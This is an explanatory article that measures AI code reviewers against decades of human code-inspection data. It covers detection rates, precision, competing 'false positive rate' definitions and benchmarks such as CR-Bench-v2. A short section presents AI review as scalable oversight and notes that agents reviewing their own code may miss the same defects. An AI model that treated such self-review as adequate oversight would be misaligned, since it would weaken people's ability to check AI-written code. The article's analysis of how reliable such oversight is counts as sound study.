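# Measuring AI code reviewers against the record of human code inspection

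## Code inspection, code review and how a reviewer is scored

In code review, someone other than the author examines source code, usually before it goes into use. Reviewers look mainly for defects, which are faults that make a program behave wrongly or insecurely. They also comment on style and readability (maintainability issues), and teams value review because it spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. For decades the reviewers were people, but now a language model often reads the proposed change as well, and some companies release certain changes that an AI reviewer has approved and no person has read.

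Judging an AI reviewer means comparing it with human reviewers, whose practices have always varied. The engineers who first measured human review, in the 1970s, watched trained teams work through code in scheduled meetings. Most reviewers today leave comments in an online tool when they have time. A percentage from one setting can be badly misleading in the other. Comparing two percentages with the same name can also mislead if their denominators differ.

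### From inspection meetings to AI reviewers

Michael Fagan, an engineer and manager at IBM, developed the formal method, inspection, in the early 1970s. His paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) divided it into five operations. He later added a planning step before them, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026).

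In planning, a moderator checks that the work is ready, picks the team and sets the time. An overview meeting then gives the team background, though Fagan thought code inspections could skip it. During preparation, each inspector studies the material alone, at about 125 lines an hour by Fagan's figures for systems programming. At the inspection meeting, a reader paraphrases the code so that the team covers every piece of logic at least once, and the others interrupt when they suspect an error. The team decides whether the error is real, someone records its type and severity, and the reading continues. In rework, the author repairs the recorded errors. In follow-up, the moderator checks the repairs, and if more than five percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

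Fagan's usual team had four members: the moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, a handbook page for the agency's software projects, names the roles by what people do in the meeting: author, moderator, reader, recorder and inspectors. It bars most managers from taking part and forbids using defect counts to evaluate authors. Meetings last two hours at most, because Fagan had seen teams find fewer errors after that. He estimated that the whole process, from overview to follow-up, takes a team of four 90 to 100 person-hours.

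Two features of the method matter to anyone who uses its numbers. First, the meeting is only for finding errors, and the team does not discuss how to fix them. *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) reports that adding even one more objective made inspections significantly worse at detecting defects. Second, "error" is a broad term. Fagan defined it as a condition that causes malfunction or prevents the expected result, but his recording form had boxes for code comments and maintainability, and his sample error list opens with a program description that "needs expansion". Some of what inspectors counted was therefore not a defect in the sense used here.

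Modern code review dropped most of these formal procedures. Open-source projects with contributors on several continents could not hold meetings, so in the 1990s they reviewed patches by email. Web tools followed, including Google's internal Mondrian in 2006 and GitHub in 2008. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the present routine. An author submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base. One or more colleagues read the diff, the list of changed lines, and attach comments. The author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. There is no moderator, and nobody has to prepare for a set time or sort the comments into defects and other remarks.

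Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Their makers write checking rules, which the tools apply by matching patterns in the text, tracing how data moves through the program, or working through possible paths with symbols in place of actual values (symbolic execution). *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) uses "false negative" for a real flaw that a tool misses and "false positive" for a spurious warning. Fagan welcomed such tools because they catch mechanical faults, leaving inspectors free to look for the faults that customers would otherwise run into.

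An AI reviewer is a language model that comments on a proposed change. The simplest kind makes one pass over the diff. Others criticise and revise their own draft review, or search the rest of the code base for context. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that also decides whether to accept a change. It sorts each part of the change into safe types, such as the removal of unused code, and risk signals, such as a suspected logic error. It accepts the change only if it finds no risk signal and rates its own confidence at eight out of ten or higher. Changes must also pass other gates, including a separate model that predicts which changes will cause incidents.

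### Why AI review counts as oversight

The case for treating AI reviewers as oversight starts with the volume of code. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of significant lines per human-landed change rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to read. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, and review is one of several candidates.

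AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the effort to make limited human supervision sufficient when AI systems produce more work, or harder work, than people can check. Much of the early worry was about work too difficult for the supervisor. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the quantity of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz presents review as a practical form of scalable oversight, because people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's capacity to write it.

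So a second system checks the code before a person relies on it. Its approval substitutes for reading that nobody did, or that somebody did in a hurry, and is only as reliable as the system's ability to catch what a careful reader would have caught. People disagree widely about whether to accept this substitute. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review, and cite Debian project guidelines that require it for every pull request. In their own survey of 2,590 developers at one large company, those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, which gives some reason for caution about the practical gain.

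*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey, so the exact share is somewhat suspect. Under this arrangement, misses may be correlated, with the reviewer overlooking the same defects as the author. A reviewer with a respectable average score can still add little protection if this happens.

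### Detection rate, precision and false alarms

Suppose some code contains 40 defects and a reviewer submits 30 findings. Twenty of the findings identify real defects, each a different one. The other ten report problems that do not exist.

| | Defect present | No defect present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a problem | 20 | 10 | 30 findings |
| Reviewer reports nothing | 20 | no natural count | |
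| Total | 40 defects | | |

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Inspection studies call it effectiveness, Fagan called it error detection efficiency, and machine learning papers call it recall. Precision is the share of the findings that are real, here 20 of 30, or 67%. The ten wrong findings are false alarms. The 20 missed defects become escaped defects if they pass review and someone finds them later. The ground truth is the list of 40 defects used to score the reviewer.

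Some other measures are also called precision and recall, or are easily confused with them. Many companies track the response rate, the share of findings on which the author acts, because their tools already record it. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), an account of a code review bot, defines "precision" as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporated and "recall" as the share of all incorporated suggestions that came from the bot. A defect that neither the bot nor any person mentioned affects neither number. *The Verification Stack* also counts a pull request on which nobody made suggestions as having perfect precision, so such pull requests can raise the average.

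Usefulness is an even looser measure. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. It counted a comment as useful if the comment identified that defect or made some other valid suggestion, including one about style. By this definition, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that looked only at the usefulness figure would overestimate how well the tool finds defects.

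### Three figures that share the name "false positive rate"

In statistics, the false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases in which nothing was wrong. That denominator can be counted for a medical test, where it is the number of healthy patients tested, but not for code review, because nobody can list all the complaints a reviewer could have made and rightly did not. One cell of the table therefore has no number, and people who quote a "false positive rate" for code review have had to choose some other denominator.

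Many evaluations report the share of findings that are wrong, which is 100% minus the precision. Others report the share of defect-free changes that receive at least one wrong finding. Still others report the average number of wrong findings per change, which can exceed one.

These measures can differ widely for the same reviewer on the same work. Suppose the 40 defects in the table are in 20 of 100 changes, and four of the ten false alarms fall on separate changes among the 80 clean ones. Then 33% of the findings are wrong, 5% of the clean changes get a wrong finding, and there are 0.1 wrong findings per change.

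The three rates also move independently. If the same reviewer, behaving exactly as before, checks 800 clean changes instead of 80, along with the same 20 faulty ones, it raises 40 false alarms on the clean changes and six on the faulty ones. Now 46 of its 66 findings, or 70%, are wrong. The share of clean changes with a wrong finding is still 5%, and wrong findings per change have fallen to about 0.06. A vendor could truthfully report that the "false positive rate" had doubled, stayed level or nearly halved.

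A reviewer's score therefore depends as much on the mix of clean and faulty changes in the test as on the reviewer. Every task in CR-Bench-v2 contains a known defect. This suits the purpose of Pereira and colleagues, but nobody can tell from their results how often an agent would disturb a developer whose change was fine.

### The denominator nobody sees

Precision is easier to establish than the detection rate. Someone only has to decide which of the 30 findings are real, though those judgments may be hard. The detection rate requires a count of all the defects present, including those that no reviewer, tester or user has noticed.

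Fagan's formula already had this difficulty, since it divided the errors found by the total errors in the product before inspection. In his example, if inspections are 50% efficient and one finds ten errors in a module, about ten remain. That calculation assumes the rate is known and uses it to estimate the total. To measure the rate, he had to wait for more errors to surface. For one business program, written at the insurer Aetna, he counted the errors found in inspection, in testing and in six months of actual use. Any error that stayed hidden longer was missing from the total, and every missing error makes the detection rate look better than it is. If the code in the table really held 60 defects, the reviewer's detection rate would be 33%, but its precision would still be 67%.

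Test sets of known defects measure detection against a list of defects instead of the true total, which is unknown. CR-Bench-v2 lists one defect for each pull request, and the score is the share of pull requests in which the agent found the listed defect. Pereira and colleagues call this the *known-defect* detection rate, because a pull request may contain other defects that nobody has labelled. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI acknowledge, in a post with the same title as the talk, that their test has the same limit because it contains only problems that people had already identified.

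A short ground-truth list can also distort precision. If a reviewer finds a real defect that isn't on the list, the finding counts as a false alarm unless a person or another model later verifies it.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm figure beside it

A reviewer can find every defect by flagging every line, but the developer learns nothing from its report. In a 4,000-line program with 40 defects, each on a different line, such a reviewer has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 1%.

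Milder versions of this happen in real evaluations. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of models that write critiques of code, used two ratings that resemble recall, one for whether a critique caught a particular bug and one for whether it left out anything serious. Long critiques that touched on many points typically scored higher on both. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a trade-off between recall and precision on a benchmark of code reviews. Two configurations of the coding tool Claude Code would rank first on recall alone, at 23% to 29%, but their precision was 7% to 8%, so a developer would read about 13 comments for each one that matches a listed issue. OpenCodeReview's own reviewer, which drops comments that the diff contradicts, had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%.

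Some researchers combine precision and recall into one number, usually the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. *CR-Bench* (2026), the benchmark's first version, also uses F1. The reviewer in the table scores 57%. A busier reviewer that makes 54 findings on the same code, 27 of them real, gets the same score, although it finds seven more defects and raises 17 more false alarms. Whether the extra defects found are worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed defect would do and how much time developers are willing to waste reading false alarms.

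## Taking a detection baseline from formal inspection data

Published detection rates for human inspection range from under 10% to over 90%, so an AI reviewer can look good or bad depending on which human figure it is compared with. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies counted. Some figures describe a single reader, others a team, and some cover several inspections in a row. The denominators also differ. Some studies divide by the number of defects an experimenter planted, and others by the number that inspectors, testers and customers happened to find.

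### Fagan's 82% and 93%

The best-known high figures come from Fagan. At Aetna, two programmers wrote a Cobol application of eight modules and 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and the code. After six months of use, 46 defects were known. Inspections had found 38 of them, which Fagan reported as 82%. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test had found the other eight.

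*Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the 93% to a later article by Fagan. The figure comes from a 6,271-line program that seven programmers wrote at IBM in the United Kingdom, and its denominator is all defects detected over the life of the product. The same article mentions two other projects, at Standard Bank of South Africa and American Express, where inspections without trained moderators found "over 50%" of the defects.

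The Aetna figure is a poor baseline for a reviewer that reads only code, because it counts defects found by both design and code inspections. If a design inspection catches 57% of the defects and a code inspection then catches 57% of the rest, together they catch about 82%. The actual split at Aetna was probably different, since some defects first appear during coding and go through only one inspection.

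The sample is also small. With 46 defects, a 95% confidence interval around Fagan's figure runs from about 69% to 91%, even before allowing for defects that nobody found.

### The 1997 benchmark

Briand and colleagues wanted to give companies a way to judge their inspections. They collected most of the published data on how many defects inspections found and how many hours each defect took. For each quantity, they took the lowest and highest credible values as limits and usually averaged the rest for a "most likely" value. They tried to exclude estimates and use only precisely collected data from actual inspections and tests.

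| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of code inspections | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Hours per defect, code inspections | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.7 |
| Hours per defect, testing | 4.5 | 6 | 17 |

The three detection rates come from different sources, and the highest is from a project at Bull HN Information Systems in which developers replaced C code with Forth. The company counted defects at the end of system testing, so the denominator leaves out any that customers found later.

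The most likely value is an average over five sources. They include Hewlett-Packard, where inspections typically found 60% to 70% of defects; a 700,000-line real-time project, where they found 64%; and IBM's Rochester laboratory, where they found 60%. One of the five is a laboratory experiment in which inspections found only 38%. If Briand and colleagues took a plain average, the field sources alone would average about 62%.

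The minimum of 19% comes from a sales and inventory system at Hewlett-Packard, and it depends heavily on which defects are counted. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) reports that inspections of this system found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects, and that unit and module testing found another 51. Leaving out the noncritical defects gives 12 out of 63, or 19%, which is probably where the figure came from. Counting all 90 inspection findings would give 64%, which would be among the higher values in the benchmark.

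#### The efficiency formula

Briand and colleagues use "efficiency" for the share of defect-detection costs that inspection saves, and not, as Fagan did, for the detection rate. For a project with code inspections followed by testing, their formula is:

efficiency = detection rate × (1 − inspection hours per defect ÷ testing hours per defect)

Suppose the code has 100 defects. Without inspection, testing finds all of them at six hours each, for a total of 600 hours. With inspection, the team finds 57 defects at 1.46 hours each, which takes about 83 hours, and testing finds the other 43 in 258 hours, for a total of 341 hours. Inspection therefore saves 259 hours, or 43% of the original 600, which matches the formula: 0.57 × (1 − 1.46 ÷ 6) = 0.43.

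The calculation assumes that testing eventually finds every defect the inspectors missed and that nobody introduces new ones in the meantime. Neither assumption fully holds in real projects, but estimating the cost of a missed defect requires some assumption like these.

The formula builds on work by Shinji Kusumoto, who objected to measuring inspections by their return on investment. Suppose two projects would each need 1,000 units of testing effort without inspection. Inspection takes 10 units of effort and saves 100 in the first project, and takes 60 and saves 600 in the second. The return on investment is nine in both cases, although the second inspection saves six times as much effort. Kusumoto instead divided the net saving by the testing effort needed without inspection, which gives 0.09 for the first project and 0.54 for the second.

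#### The simulation and the five levels

A single calculation from the most likely values doesn't show how much inspections vary, so Briand and colleagues ran a simulation 2,000 times. In each run, the program drew a value for every input from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly from the minimum to the most likely value and then falls linearly to the maximum. It then used the formula to calculate the efficiency from these values. The efficiencies ranged from 0.13 to 0.64, with a mean of 0.39 and a median of 0.40.

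The researchers then divided the results into five groups of equal size:

| Level | Efficiency of code inspections |
|---|---|
| 5 (best fifth) | above 0.48 |
| 4 | above 0.43, up to 0.48 |
| 3 | above 0.37, up to 0.43 |
| 2 | above 0.31, up to 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.31 or less |

The worked example comes to 0.431 before rounding, right on the border between levels 3 and 4. The most likely inputs produce an above-average result because the detection rates are skewed. Their triangular distribution peaks at 0.57, but its minimum lies much further below the peak than its maximum lies above it, so the mean is only 0.49. A reader can therefore quote 57% as the benchmark's peak or 49% as its average.

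The detection rate has by far the most influence on the efficiency score. Its correlation with the score across the simulated runs was 0.91, compared with 0.27 for testing effort and −0.25 for inspection effort. But a large enough change in testing effort can still move a team several levels. If automated tests cut the time needed to find a defect to three hours, the inspection in the example would score 0.29 and fall to level 1, even though the inspectors had found the same defects. The detection rate is therefore the better measure of how much a reviewer catches.

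### Why a later survey found only 34%

*A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports much lower detection rates, with a mean of 34%, a median of 30%, and a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. Its data overlap with the 1997 data, and both include Hewlett-Packard's 60% to 70%. The difference comes mostly from the other entries.

Many of them are experiments, in which the researchers know the defects in advance. This can greatly change the reported detection rate. Suppose a program contains 100 defects. Inspectors find 40, testers and users later find 30 more, and nobody finds the last 30. A company would report that its inspectors found 40 of 70 defects, or 57%. An experimenter who had planted all 100 would report 40%. The inspectors did equally well in both cases, but the reported rates differ by 17 points, almost as much as the two surveys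 differ.

Wagner also defines inspection broadly, as any reading of a document to find defects. His list mixes formal team inspections with individual reading, and includes documents other than code. It also includes second inspections of material a team had already inspected, which tend to find less. In one study, the first inspection found 46% of the defects and the second found 21%.

A larger distortion comes from one experiment that supplies 16 entries. Wagner reproduces a table that breaks down its results by four reading methods (rows) and reading times of 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8 hours (columns). The values range from 8.5% to 20.9%, and the lowest is also the minimum of his overall range. He does not say whether the columns are successive periods of the same inspections or separate groups of inspectors who read for different lengths of time. If the columns are successive periods, each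 row has to be added up, and the complete inspections found between 57% and 67% of the defects. Without this table, the other entries average about 44%, with ranges taken at their midpoints.

The top of the range, 92.7%, has a similar problem. It is the sum of two figures for the space shuttle's software, 85.4% for inspections before a build and 7.3% for other inspections. Wagner's mean is a useful warning that 57% does not apply everywhere, but it is much less useful as a baseline because it does not correspond to any single kind of inspection.

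### Experiments with known defects

Controlled experiments at least partly avoid the problem of not knowing the total number of defects, but their participants read unfamiliar programs and have no stake in the product.

Glenford Myers published one of the earliest inspection experiments in 1978. In it, 59 highly experienced data processing professionals tested or inspected a PL/I program. Walkthroughs and inspections found 38% of its errors on average, according to Briand and colleagues. This is the laboratory result in their 57% average.

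In *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, Lim and colleagues had three teams of two inspect the same four Pascal programs, which were 573 to 906 lines long. Earlier experiments had established 16 faults in these programs. One team found 13 of them, another found seven and the third found two, for an average detection rate of 46% (22 of 48 possible detections). The best team consisted of two graduate students, one of whom had never worked in industry, while the worst consisted of two engineers with four years of industrial experience each.

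The 46% was measured on faults that were probably harder to find than those in newly written code, because the programs were already very reliable and each had been through more than a million random test cases. The figure also relies on an incomplete list of known faults, since one team found a real fault that all the earlier testing and reading had missed. Few inspection studies report the number of false alarms about serious errors, but in this experiment the teams raised only three.

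Victor Basili and Richard Selby measured code reading without a formal inspection, and Wagner cites their experiment twice with different results. He gives the mean detection rates for three rounds as 59%, 38% and 57% in one place and as 47%, 39% and 36% in another. He does not reconcile them, so the safest summary is a range of 36% to 59%. In both sets, readers differed widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 28 percentage points. A baseline from two or three readers could easily be 15 points away from the average of a larger group.

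John Knight and Ann Myers got a higher figure in an experiment described in the 1995 review by Porter and colleagues. Fourteen graduate students inspected a C program of more than 4,000 lines and found 30 of its 45 planted defects, or 67%. They worked in four phases, each directed at one class of defect, and the experimenters had chosen the planted defects to match those classes. Inspectors on a real project don't have this advantage, so 67% is probably near the upper end of what the method can do.

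These experiments do not show that teams find more defects than single readers. The team results of 38% and 46% fall within the range for individual code reading. But the experiments used different programs, defects and people, and a fair test of team size has to hold those constant or assign them at random.

### One, two or four reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, on a project to build a compiler for the developers of a telephone switching system. For each piece of code, usually about 300 lines, the researchers decided at random whether one, two or four reviewers would inspect it. They also varied whether a second team inspected the same code and, if so, whether the author repaired the defects the first team had found before the second team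 began. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

Because this was a live project, nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The researchers considered estimating the total from the overlap between reviewers, but found the method unsuitable for their data. They instead compared defects found per thousand lines, assuming that random assignment would give each arrangement code of similar quality. Their results therefore show which arrangement found more, but do not give a detection rate in the sense used here.

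Teams of two and teams of four did equally well. Individual members of the larger teams found no more defects during preparation, and their meetings produced no more new ones. The larger teams also rejected more of the individuals' issues in their meetings, possibly including some real defects. Splitting four reviewers into two separate teams of two made no difference either.

In the paper's detailed results, inspections by a single reviewer found fewer defects than those by two or four, and the researchers stopped using single reviewers after only seven inspections because the arrangement was ineffective. The abstract reports that the arrangements "did not significantly influence" detection, which later writers often repeat as a finding that team size does not matter. Seven inspections is a small sample, but it is plausible that a single reviewer finds fewer defects. *An Analysis of Defect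 Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, reports that team inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found about three times as many defects per page as audits by one reviewer. That comparison is weaker, since the two groups examined different code and the audited code was all new.

In the Lucent study, 18% of the issues that teams accepted at their meetings were defects that affected how the program worked or performed, 60% concerned readability and coding standards, and 22% led to no change. A human baseline for precision could therefore be 18% or 78%, depending on whether readability and coding standards issues count as real findings. Before the meetings, only 13% of the issues on individual reviewers' lists turned out to be true defects.

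#### What explained the differences

The number of defects found varied widely between inspections, whatever the size of the team. To find out why, three of the researchers and a new co-author used the same data to build a statistical model of the number of defects each inspection found (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*). The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and the presence of two particular reviewers together explained about half of the variance. Once the model included these factors, team size explained almost nothing more (p = 0.6; chance alone would often produce a difference as large).

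The first two factors probably reflect the code more than the inspectors, since longer code contains more defects and some parts of a compiler are harder to write. The effect of the two reviewers matters more for a baseline. If adding one particular colleague changes the result more than doubling the team does, then the outcome of comparing an AI reviewer with a handful of people depends largely on who those people are. A defensible baseline needs enough reviewers to average out such differences, or at least a report of how much the individuals differed.

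These results all come from one project at one company, and most of the developers had little experience with C++, the language they were inspecting. Four reviewers could well outperform two on code that needs several kinds of specialist knowledge.

### Is the published record too favourable?

In their 1995 review, Porter and colleagues concluded that the benefits of inspections are "often overstated" and the costs understated. They mainly criticized companies' claims about the money and time saved. Bell-Northern Research, for example, calculated that each hour of inspection avoided 33 hours of maintenance. The calculation assumes that every defect found in inspection would otherwise have reached a customer, but testing would have caught some first.

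Other savings estimates price each inspection finding at the average cost of finding a defect in testing. Porter and colleagues objected that many findings have no effect on how the program runs, so no test would have found them. They added that testers usually run the same tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code, and that faster machines had made testing cheaper since the early studies.

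These objections apply directly to the efficiency score of Briand and colleagues, which credits inspection with saving the full cost of testing for every defect it finds. They affect the detection rates less. But a detection rate is too high if the inspectors' count includes maintainability issues that no later stage could have found and added to the total. Fagan's recording forms had room for such issues, so his figures may be somewhat too high.

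Publication bias is a more serious threat to the rates themselves. Briand and colleagues raised it against their own benchmark. Organizations whose inspections went badly have little reason to publish the results, and may not have collected enough data to do so. *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment* (Shull, Feldman and colleagues, 2007) provides some later evidence of this reluctance. When the researchers asked several NASA centers for their inspection records, most of the centers worried that the data could make a project or center look bad, and the researchers had to sign agreements on its use before they got access. Fagan wrote in 2002 that organizations often carried out inspections poorly, with results well below their potential. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because he by then ran a company that promoted inspections, but if he was right, the published successes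 are better than ordinary practice.

#### How well the benchmark withstands missing failures

Briand and colleagues tested how much the missing failures could change the benchmark. They lowered the minimum detection rate in small steps, as if unsuccessful projects had been added to the record, and rebuilt the benchmark each time. Then they checked how many of 2,000 simulated inspections would stay at the same level. They considered the benchmark robust as long as at least 75% did.

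For code inspections, the benchmark passed as long as the minimum fell by no more than 15% of the range between minimum and maximum, which allows a drop from 0.19 to about 0.11. It also passed when the researchers raised the maximum cost of inspection by up to 50% of its range. The result was closer when they changed the shape of the distributions, with exactly 75% of the classifications unchanged. They thought the literature would have to be "quite biased" to exceed these limits, but they left the question open.

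This is only a partial reply, because the test lowers the minimum detection rate but leaves the most likely value at 0.57. If successful projects dominate the record, that value is probably too high, and the test cannot reveal this. Even with the lowest minimum tested, the average detection rate in the benchmark falls only from 49% to 46%. The test shows that a few unpublished disasters would not matter much, but it cannot rule out that typical inspections were much worse than the published ones.

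Because of this bias, an AI reviewer that beats 57% on a comparable count has outperformed mostly successful inspection programs, while one that reaches only 45% may still be as good as the inspections most companies ran.

### Baselines by condition

A human baseline should first have the same denominator as the AI reviewer's detection rate. Results from planted or previously known defects should be compared with the experiments, and results based on everything that testers and users found afterwards with the field figures. The number of reviewers should match next, but the Lucent study indicates only that one reviewer finds less than two in the field and gives no detection rate for either.

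| Who inspected | How the total was counted | Detection rate | Source and main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, code inspection only | Field: defects found by any means up to a cutoff | 57% most likely, 49% on average, range 19% to 70% | Briand and colleagues; successful programs are probably over-represented |
| Team, design and code inspections together | Field: defects found up to six months into use | 82% | Fagan; unsuitable for a reviewer that reads only code |
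| One reviewer | Field | No rate available; fewer defects per thousand lines than two reviewers | Porter and colleagues; only seven inspections by one person |
| Professionals, walkthroughs and inspections | Experiment: known errors in one program | 38% | Myers, as reported by Briand and colleagues |
| Teams of two | Experiment: 16 known faults in four programs | 46%, with single teams at 13%, 44% and 81% | So and colleagues; very reliable programs, so the faults were probably hard to find |
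| Students working in specialised phases | Experiment: 45 planted defects | 67% | Knight and Myers, as reported by Porter and colleagues; the defects matched the phases |
| Individual code readers | Experiment | 36% to 59% | Basili and Selby, as reported by Wagner; two conflicting sets of results |

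## Correcting the baseline for present-day code review

The inspection figures describe people who prepared alone and met as a team, and whose only job was to find errors. A colleague who reads a pull request between other tasks works under different conditions and probably finds fewer of its defects. Yet people still apply the older numbers to the newer practice. For example, the blog Entropic Thoughts states that code review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time, citing a 2003 book.

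The field studies of modern code review do not provide a replacement detection rate, because the researchers did not know how many defects the code contained. A realistic baseline has to combine records of what reviewers comment on with experiments in which researchers planted defects.

### How much lighter review has become

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes reviewed at Google between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. The median review took less than four hours, including any waiting. More than 80% of changes involved at most one round of resolving comments.

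The purpose of review had also changed. One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told the researchers that its main aim was to make developers write code others could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. If Fagan was right that inspectors find fewer defects when they have any other objective, equally able reviewers would find fewer at Google than in an inspection meant only to find defects.

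The loss of the inspection meeting probably matters less than the loss of scheduled preparation. Kamalı and colleagues cite one study in which inspectors found most defects while preparing alone, and another that found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without meetings.

### Most findings are not functional defects

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what developers at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Of the 873 programmers who answered the survey, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers then classified 570 comments from 200 discussion threads. Only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects, mostly small slips in logic such as an unhandled corner case, and five concerned security. Another 165 (29%) suggested code improvements, such as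 removing unused code or making a passage easier to read.

The 14% is a share of all comments, including replies, so it does not measure precision. The sample contained only threads with at least two comments, which excludes any defect that an author fixed without replying. Reviewers may also have said little about defects because the code had few.

The interviews suggest that reviewers were missing some defects. One senior developer had often seen colleagues comment on formatting and overlook security problems. Programmers rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding of a change, and 82% said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper.

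Two other research groups separated maintainability issues from functional defects, which affect how the program runs. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) covered nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by student groups. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified code changes instead of review comments. It covered more than 1,400 changes that authors made during review in two projects, ConQAT and GROMACS.

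| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share that was functional |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, formal inspections | Issues that led to a change | 23% |
| Company reviews | Findings, without false alarms | 23% |
| Student reviews | Findings, without false alarms | 15% |
| ConQAT, random sample of tasks | Changes made during review | 19% |
| ConQAT, 100 most recent tasks | Changes made during review | 25% |
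| GROMACS | Changes made during review | 31% |

The formal inspections at Lucent produced much the same mix of maintainability issues and defects as the later reviews. In both kinds of review, a count of everything reviewers report consists mostly of remarks about readability and structure. The large share of maintainability issues is therefore not evidence that today's reviewers find fewer defects.

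The exact percentages depend on local circumstances. The company's developers and the students had already tested their code, which would have removed some functional defects before review. Beller and colleagues classified a change as functional when the category was unclear, and they included changes that authors made without a reviewer's prompting, which were 10% to 22% of the total.

In absolute terms, reviews led to few functional changes. The random ConQAT sample averaged about 1.7 per task and GROMACS about 1.1, and more than half of the GROMACS tasks went through review without any change. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 developers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed, and only two said the comments had found a bug.

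### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, most of them working in software, review a Java change of about 140 lines in an online review tool. The researchers did not mention security at first. Each participant's change contained an ordinary corner-case bug and one of two vulnerabilities. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other let an employee buying extra vacation days enter a negative number and receive money instead of paying it. After the review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

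*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, in which reviewers received the prompt before the review. The 160-line change they reviewed had two vulnerabilities. It protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak, and it wrote users' private data to an error log. Of the 150 participants, 33 received no special instructions, 41 received instructions to focus on security, and 76 received those same instructions and a security checklist.

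| Planted defect | Ordinary review | With a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | no further detections |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) after the warning |
| Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) after the warning |
| Weak password algorithm | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%), separate group |
| Private data in error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%), separate group |

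In an ordinary review, a single reviewer's chance of noticing a vulnerability ranged from 3% to 65%, depending on the vulnerability. An average of these rates would mostly reflect which vulnerabilities the researchers chose to plant.

In the 2022 paper, the detection rate rose from 12% for uninstructed reviewers to 54% for instructed ones, about four and a half times, when both vulnerabilities and all the instructed groups are pooled. The paper's statement that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability refers to an odds ratio. The checklists did not significantly improve detection further, even though both versions had items covering the planted flaws. Much of the shortfall in ordinary review therefore seems to come from where reviewers direct their attention.

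Inattention does not explain every miss, since two thirds of the participants who reviewed the negative-number flaw still missed it after the warning. Some had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability. A prompt may also help only with the defects it mentions, since nobody who missed the corner-case bug the first time found it when they looked again.

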